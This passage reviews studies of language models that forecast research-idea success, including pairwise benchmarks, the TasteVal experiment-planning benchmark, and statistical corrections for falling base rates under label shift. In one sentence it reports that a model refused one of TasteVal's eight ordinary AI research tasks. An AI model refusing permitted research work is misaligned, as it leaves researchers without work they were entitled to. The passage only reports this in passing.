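### Experts, unpublished ideas and shortcuts

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the test pairs, all about language models, with five researchers on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, would have raised the researchers' total to just 27. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on pairs like these could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The researchers also spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement,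 much less than most people would spend choosing a project.

Published papers leave out many failed ideas, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas. Each pair compared a new way of prompting a language model with an existing method. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours per idea finding out whether it worked. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the existing method would have matched the system if 21 of the new ideas had failed, but Wen and colleagues don't report how many did.

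A model could also do well by taking a shortcut, such as always preferring the newer or more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, though it leaned slightly towards longer and more complicated ideas. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. The human experts often chose wrongly on pairs where the more mathematically complex idea had lost.

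### Learning from leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from the language-processing leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website, since closed, that ranked methods by their scores on shared benchmarks. They trained small models, with about 8 billion parameters, to pick the better idea in a pair. The best model did so in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no training on the task. A model had to pick the better idea with the pair shown in either order, so one that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

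Mule and colleagues grouped the ideas on each leaderboard by year and put about 80% of each group into training and 20% into testing. The model was therefore tested on ideas from the same periods as those it learned from, so the 77.1% doesn't measure how well it predicts later research.

The closest Mule and colleagues came to testing on later work was a set of 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results published in 2024 or later. The model that had scored 77.1% scored 45.7% on these pairs. The best version reached 49.1%, and GPT-5 reached 46.0%. The drop can't be attributed to time alone, because the later pairs also came from different fields and included close contests, which the main set left out. On the 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025, their best model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, too small a difference to mean much.

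Favoring the newer idea is a shortcut on these leaderboards, and how well it works depends on how fast a field is moving. The newer idea won 57% of the training pairs and the older one 18%, while the rest paired ideas from the same year. Choosing the newer idea would have been right in about 76% of the pairs from different years. The most accurate model scored 85% when the newer idea had won and 70% when the older one had, although the descriptions omitted dates. Another version sometimes gave explanations that called one idea more recent, also without seeing dates. Newer ideas often beat older ones while a direction is improving quickly. A value model that learned to favor newer ideas in those years would probably overrate new proposals once progress slowed.

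### Choosing experiments within a fixed problem

*TasteVal* comes closer to real research, because the model has to plan a series of experiments and learn from each result. It has eight AI research tasks. The model under test describes each experiment it wants to try, and a separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. In a sample task that wasn't part of the final test, the goal was to pick the most useful 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

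Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone made little difference. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

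Since December 2025, this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models. Ignoring how much computing they used, the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark also gives models a clear score to optimize. When its developers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

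In a side test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks before anyone ran them. The models could see the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. Error was the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the average change between earlier scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608. Identical experiments don't always get identical scores, so even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211.

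This is a small version of predicting from the state of a research direction, since each forecast can draw on the run's recent gains. But a run lasts only 40 hours of computing, and the problem never changes. *TasteVal* states that it doesn't measure how well a model picks problems worth solving. The two studies of paired ideas also fix the goal. All three therefore test choices within a problem, and none tests whether a model can tell when a laboratory should switch directions.

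The efficiency measure could also miss depletion. If a problem became ten times as hard for experts and models alike, both would need ten times as much computing, and the ratio would stay at 2.3.

### Training on one period and testing on a later one

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did train on one period and test on the next, but their models predicted citations instead of experimental results. They trained the models to pick which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, using 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, and tested them on 904 pairs from 2025. The table gives the accuracy of six of the trained models, from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family, with parameter counts in billions.

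| Model | Pairs from the training period | Pairs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 72.8% | 65.9% |

The newer generation kept its accuracy on the later papers, while the older one lost seven or eight points. Two weaker models did slightly better on the later papers. The two generations may differ because the Qwen3 versions date from July 2025, and their general training data may have covered some of that year's topics. Tong and colleagues report that training on citations still helped when they used only papers published after each model's release. That shows the improvement wasn't simply due to memorizing those papers, but it doesn't show that old data are as good as new. The 2025 papers also had little time to collect citations,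 so the later test partly measures early attention.

Wen and colleagues found weak evidence of the same problem. They also trained GPT-3.5, whose general training data end in September 2021, on their pairs, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did much better partly because it had more recent knowledge of AI research, but GPT-4.1 is also a stronger model.

The effect of a longer gap between the years of training and test data is clearer for ordinary text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models do worse as this gap grows, and that the loss is larger when the test data come after the training data than when they come before. Other work on research ideas splits papers by date but doesn't measure payoff. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a model on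 papers from 2024 and scores proposals by how closely they resemble papers from 2025.

*Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) used dated results from 15 AstraZeneca laboratory tests, each covering about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds. The study split each test's history into five periods, trained models on the first one, two or three, adjusted them on the next and evaluated them on the one after that. The share of compounds that passed changed more over time in tests specific to one drug project than in general tests, such as those for solubility. It rose in some projects and fell in others.

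A rising pass rate doesn't mean that finding a better drug got easier, because a compound passed if it was stronger than a fixed threshold, even if chemists already had a much stronger one. Friesacher and colleagues found that large changes between periods made the predicted probabilities less reliable. They also measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen passing compound above a randomly chosen failing one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Their most consistent method for the project tests, an average of 25 neural networks, ranged from 61% to 96%. But they always tested on the period right after the one used for adjustment, so their results don't show how quickly forecasts go out of date.

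For clinical trials, *SPOT* (2023) compares predicted chances of success with actual results in phases I, II and III. Its predictions were close to the actual rates for trials it gave a high chance of success. Trials that failed were harder to identify, which is worrying for a field where failures are becoming more common. However, a trial's phase doesn't show how mature its field is, since a phase III trial can belong to a very young field.

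None of these studies separates the early, high-yield years of a field from its mature ones.

### Why pairwise accuracy can hide a falling base rate

A model can keep the same accuracy on pairs while the ideas it recommends fail more and more often. Take the earlier chooser with s = 0.8 for good ideas and f = 0.2 for bad ones. Shown one of each, it picks only the good one 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases it picks both or neither and has to guess, which adds 16 points. In general,

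pairwise accuracy = (1 + s − f) / 2

which here is 80%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula, because every pair contains one good idea and one bad one however rare good ideas have become.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs with one good and one bad idea | 42% | 9.5% |
| Random pairs with two bad ideas | 49% | 90% |
| Pairwise accuracy on the mixed pairs | 80% | 80% |
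| Hit rate among all the ideas the chooser picks | 63% | 17% |

At the lower base rate, nine in ten random pairs contain no good idea. A benchmark that needs a winner in every pair must either drop these pairs or count the less bad idea as the winner. Wen and colleagues removed ties, and their better idea is the one that did better in the paper that compared them, so it may not improve on the best method elsewhere. Tong and colleagues matched papers by field and date, so each pair has a winner whether its topic is fading or booming.

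A model that compares research proposals perfectly still can't pick a good one if none of them is good. If a laboratory uses such a model to choose the best of ten proposals, and the base rate of good proposals is 30%, at least one of the ten is good 97% of the time. With a base rate of 5%, that falls to 40%, and in the other 60% of cases the laboratory ends up with a bad proposal even though the model made every comparison correctly.

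### A test that would separate early from mature phases

A better test would start with many research directions that have full records of attempts, including the failures and the effort each attempt took. The test records of the chess engine Stockfish are a good candidate, and logs kept by AI research agents could supply more. The model would train on the first tenth of the attempts in each direction, then forecast the results of the second tenth, the third and so on. Ordering attempts by the effort already spent, instead of by date, would separate early work in a new direction from late work in an old one, even if both happened in the same year.

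A second copy of the model should be trained on attempts from just before each test period. If it forecasts well where the first copy fails, the problem was the first copy's early training data. If both fail, the later ideas may be hard for anyone to predict. Some attempts in every period should also be chosen at random from the available ideas, to measure the base rate of success.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) warns that a language model shown only older papers may still have been trained on the later ones. Testing the model on experiments that haven't been run yet would avoid this problem.

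For each period, the test should report how well the model ranks ideas, its average forecast next to the actual success rate, and the payoff per unit of effort from the research directions it would have chosen. If its forecasts become too high but it still ranks a good idea above a bad one 80% of the time, only its probabilities need correcting. If it ranks them correctly only 55% of the time, correcting the probabilities won't restore the ranking. The model could also rank ideas well within every direction and still lead the laboratory to choose the wrong direction, and only the third measure would show this.

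## Correcting predictions when successes become rarer

If only the base rate of success has changed, a laboratory can correct a value model's inflated forecasts without retraining the model. Statisticians call this situation label shift. The share of successes changes, but successes still look like earlier successes and failures like earlier failures. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before.

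### Deriving the correction

Suppose a model accurately gave a certain kind of idea a 70% chance of success when the base rate was 30%, so seven of every ten such ideas worked and three failed. The base rate then falls to 5%. Successes of every kind are now a sixth as common as before (5/30), and failures are 1.36 times as common (95/70). The seven successes become 1.17 and the three failures become 4.07, so the chance of success is now 1.17/(1.17 + 4.07), or 22%.

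The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For an idea with given features,

odds of success = π/(1 − π) × P(features | success) / P(features | failure)

Under label shift the last ratio stays the same, so only the base-rate odds change. If the base rate goes from π₀ to π₁, then

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

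If the success rate falls from 30% to 5%, the odds are multiplied by (0.05/0.95)/(0.30/0.70) = 0.123. A 70% forecast has odds of 2.33, which become 0.287, or a probability of 22% again.

| Forecast learned at a 30% base rate | Corrected for a 5% base rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 70% |

A laboratory that runs only ideas with a better than even chance would now need an uncorrected forecast of at least 89%.

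### Why one correction leaves the ranking alone

Multiplying every idea's odds by the same number changes the forecasts but not their ranking. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) make the same point in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* about adding a constant to the logarithm of the odds. If a laboratory has money for exactly 20 experiments and one pool of ideas to choose from, the correction doesn't change which 20 it runs.

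The correction matters when the laboratory compares forecasts with a fixed standard, such as the cost of an experiment. It can also matter when the pool contains several research directions whose base rates have changed by different amounts. Suppose the base rate has fallen from 30% to 5% in a mature direction but is still 30% in a younger one, and the model gives 70% to an idea in the mature direction and 40% to an idea in the younger one. Correcting each direction separately lowers the first forecast to 22% and leaves the second at 40%, so the idea in the younger direction now ranks higher.

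*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalizes this idea. In its medical example, the share of people who are ill changes differently in each age group, but the symptoms of a given illness at a given age stay the same. For a laboratory, research direction would take the place of age.

### Estimating the new base rate without outcomes

The correction needs the new base rate, which a laboratory would ideally know before it has run many new experiments. It may be able to work the rate out from the forecasts alone. Suppose the model flags a share *s* of good ideas and *f* of bad ones, as the chooser in the hit-rate example does with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. The share of all ideas that it flags is

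q = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the model flags 23% of new ideas, the estimated base rate is (0.23 − 0.20)/0.60, or 5%. Using the flagged share as the base rate would overstate it nearly fivefold, because most of the flagged ideas are bad.

This is the confusion-matrix method, named after the table of how often a model flags each kind of case. Lipton and colleagues credit epidemiologists with an early version from 1966. They extended the theory to modern models and any number of outcomes, and proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples of old and new cases grow. The model's probabilities needn't be accurate, because the method uses only how often the model flags good and bad ideas. But the method requires label shift, every outcome to appear in the old data, and *s* to differ from *f*.

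Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already described the confusion-matrix method as standard and proposed an iterative one. It starts from the old base rate and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every original forecast for the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Average the corrected forecasts, and use the average as the next estimate.

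In the running example, flagged ideas start with a forecast of 63% and the others with 10%. When 23% of ideas are flagged, the estimated success rate goes from 30% to 22%, 17%, 14% and eventually 5%. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five steps in their simulations. With a model this crude, five steps reach only 11%, and getting within half a point of 5% takes about two dozen steps.

When a model gives only yes-or-no predictions, the iterative method and the confusion matrix method give the same estimate of the base rate. With graded forecasts, the iterative method can use more of the information. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data split equally between two classes, then tested it on samples in which one class made up 10%. The iterative method estimated that share at 14.7%, and the confusion matrix method at 18.1%. Both estimates erred towards the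 50% share in the training data. A laboratory that made this kind of error would underestimate how far its base rate had fallen.

The corrected forecasts were still much more accurate than the originals. A network trained on equal numbers of patients with and without diabetes classified 67.4% of cases correctly on medical records in which 20% of patients had the disease. Correcting its forecasts with the iterative estimate of that rate, 24.8%, raised accuracy to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% it reached with the true rate.

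Later estimators mostly refine these two methods. The iterative method needs calibrated forecasts, meaning that about 70% of the old ideas given a 70% chance did succeed. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, but *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that the iterative method beats the confusion-matrix methods when the forecasts are suitably calibrated first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method that updates the estimated base rate after each new case, and reports better results than the iterative method on two standard image collections.

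Igiraneza and colleagues focus on how uncertain the estimated base rate is. Their method sorts forecasts into eight groups, learns how successes and failures are distributed across them, and returns a range of plausible values. Its ranges were narrower than those of other methods when the underlying model was good and there were many old cases with known outcomes. All these tests used data such as images, product reviews and virus sequences, and research proposals may be harder.

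### How the estimate goes wrong

The estimate depends on *s* and *f* staying at their old values. The table shows what happens to the standing example when they don't.

| What has changed since the early years | True base rate | Share of ideas flagged | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Bad ideas imitate old winners as well (f = 0.3) | 5% | 32.5% | 21% |
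| New successes look unlike old ones as well (s = 0.5) | 5% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| The base rate is the same, but the model misses most good ideas (s = 0.3) | 30% | 23% | 5% |

Bad ideas could start to look like past successes because people imitate those successes when writing proposals, especially if they know that a model will score the proposals. The laboratory would then believe that a flagged idea has a 51% chance of success when the true chance is 12%.

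If new successes don't resemble the old ones, the estimate is half the true rate, and the laboratory may give up on the direction too soon.

The last row is the most worrying. Good ideas in this direction are as common as before, but the model flags the same share of ideas as it would if about seven in eight of the good ones had disappeared. The laboratory could not tell from the flagged share which had happened.

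Small samples make the estimated base rate unreliable even when label shift holds exactly. With 200 new ideas, the standard error of the flagged share is √(0.23 × 0.77/200), or 3 points. Dividing by s − f = 0.6 gives a standard error of 5 points for the base rate, which is itself only 5%. On average, the model would flag 46 of the 200 ideas if the base rate is 5%, and 40 if no good ideas are left. At a base rate of 5%, it would flag fewer than 40 about one time in seven, making the estimate negative. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,900 ideas.

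Weaker models need far more ideas. A model with s = 0.64 and f = 0.35 picks the good idea from a pair of one good and one bad idea about 64% of the time, roughly as often as Wen and colleagues' system did on the pairs that experts also judged. With 200 ideas, the standard error would be about 12 points. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) compared six estimators and found that the confusion-matrix method sometimes produced very large errors. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, s − f was below 0.05.

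The laboratory also has to estimate *s* and *f*. If it measures *f* on 100 old failures, the standard error is 4 points, which adds about 6 points of uncertainty to the base-rate estimate. Many fields have trouble finding even 100 old failures because few people record them.

Ignoring uncertainty about how far base rates have shifted can make later decisions overconfident. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, simulated a system that gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. When the system had only 100 old and 100 new cases and treated its estimate of the shift as exact, its sets contained the right answer much less often than that. They instead find every combination of base rates consistent with the data and allow for the worst one.

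### Whether depletion is label shift

Saerens and colleagues assume that whoever assembled the training data chose cases by outcome, as when a medical study recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Researchers can't choose ideas that way, because they don't know whether an idea will succeed until they try it. They choose ideas by their features, such as whether they use a technique that worked elsewhere.

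Lipton and colleagues also note that label shift suits problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In research, an idea's features usually help cause its success, so covariate shift may be a more natural assumption. Under covariate shift, the mix of ideas changes, but an idea with given features keeps the same chance of success.

Suppose 41% of early ideas use a technique that works 70% of the time, and the rest work 2% of the time, so the base rate of success is 30%. Researchers then try most of the ideas that use the technique, until these make up only 4.4% of the remaining ideas and the base rate is 5%. Each of them still has a 70% chance of working, but the label-shift correction would cut its forecast to 22% and lead the laboratory to pass over its best remaining ideas.

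The two assumptions also give different base rates. Under covariate shift, the model's forecasts remain right without correction, so the new base rate is their average over the new ideas. In the standing example, where 23% of ideas are flagged, that average is 22%, which is also the iterative method's estimate after its first step. Under label shift, the new base rate is 5%.

The data do rule out label shift when the flagged share falls outside the range from *f* to *s*. In the example of the technique, a model that flagged every idea using it would have flagged about 18% of the early failures, so *f* is about 18%. A flagged share of 4.4% is below that, and the formula would return a negative base rate. The same thing happens when a laboratory has already run every idea that its model flagged. From a pool of 1,000 ideas with a base rate of 30%, 620 would remain, 60 of them good and none flagged.

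Real depletion probably lies between the two assumptions. If researchers took good ideas partly for reasons missing from the records, the remaining ideas with the same recorded features would be worse than earlier ones, and the old forecasts would be too high. But researchers would also have taken the most recognisable good ideas first, which would lower *s* and make the estimated base rate too low.

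*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* includes a similar test. It trained estimators on documents about books and electronics, half of them positive, then changed the overall share of positive documents by adding or removing only positive documents about books. In the most extreme case, none of these were left, and the share fell from 50% to 25%. Methods that had worked well when the positive documents kept their old mix of topics tended to do worse. The paper also warns that label shift is "difficult to fulfil or verify" in practice.

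A correction that rests on a false assumption can still be better than none. *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of methods for cases where the features of each class also drift, found that adjusting for label shift consistently improved results. How well the base rate could be estimated depended on the kind of drift. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a system was trained on street images from Singapore and tested on images from Boston. Even with the true ratios of the two cities' label shares, its sets of answers contained the right one less than 90% of the time, probably because the objects themselves looked different. Their wider ranges made up for part of this. But the ranges narrow as more data arrive, so a large sample can make a laboratory more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

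Even a perfect correction for label shift adjusts only the predicted chance of success. If the remaining successes are also smaller or more expensive to reach, forecasts of payoff will stay too high.

### What it costs to find out another way

Testing a random sample of new ideas estimates the base rate without assuming anything about *s* and *f*. If a laboratory tests 100 ideas at random and five succeed, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. In the running example, scoring 200 unlabelled proposals gives roughly as much information about the base rate as testing 20 at random, but only if label shift holds.

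Most of these random trials fail. At a base rate of 5%, 100 of them produce about 5 successes, while 100 trials of flagged ideas would produce about 17, so the laboratory gives up about 12 successes to learn the base rate.

It can learn the rate more cheaply by sampling flagged and unflagged ideas separately. It would run the flagged ones anyway, so the only extra cost is a sample of the others. Suppose it runs 100 flagged ideas and 50 unflagged ones chosen at random, and finds the success rates to be 17% and 1.3%. Weighting these by the shares of the pool gives

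0.23 × 17% + 0.77 × 1.3% = 5%

with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 50 unflagged trials cost the laboratory about 8 successes. They also show how many good ideas the model now misses, which no amount of scoring would reveal. With so few expected successes among them, though, a sample of 50 would often contain none.

For medical AI systems, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also suggests sampling within groups to measure a base rate efficiently. It notes that detecting a change in the base rate takes fewer known outcomes than detecting a change in how features relate to outcomes. A laboratory might therefore notice that successes have become rarer well before it can tell whether its model can still be used to identify them.

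Giving older results less weight requires no extra experiments. Suppose the base rate was 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% in four successive periods, with 100 randomly chosen ideas tested in each. The plain average is 16%. If each period counts half as much as the one after it, the average is 10%, which is closer but still twice the current rate. Using only the last period gives 5% on average, but the estimate is noisier because it uses 100 results instead of 400. Most records also come from ideas that people selected as promising, not at random, so a weighted average of them estimates the recent hit rate, not the base rate. Where results take years to arrive, even the newest ones come from an older pool of ideas.

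Correcting each direction separately makes the shortage of data worse. If 200 new ideas are spread evenly over ten directions, each direction has 20, and the standard error of each base rate estimated from the flags is about 16 percentage points. Rankings based on these estimates would mostly reflect chance.

Pooling related directions reduces the noise in their estimated base rates. Suppose similar directions have had an average base rate of 10%, and they have been alike enough for that average to count as much as 30 trials. A direction with 1 success in 20 random trials then gets an estimate of (3 + 1)/(30 + 20), or 8%, instead of 5%. This works well if the directions are in a similar state. But a nearly exhausted direction with no successes in 20 trials still gets an estimate of 6%, and pooling would pull the estimate too low for a direction that a new instrument has just reopened. Pooling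 therefore shrinks differences in base rate that could have changed the ranking, and only more trials in each direction would restore them.
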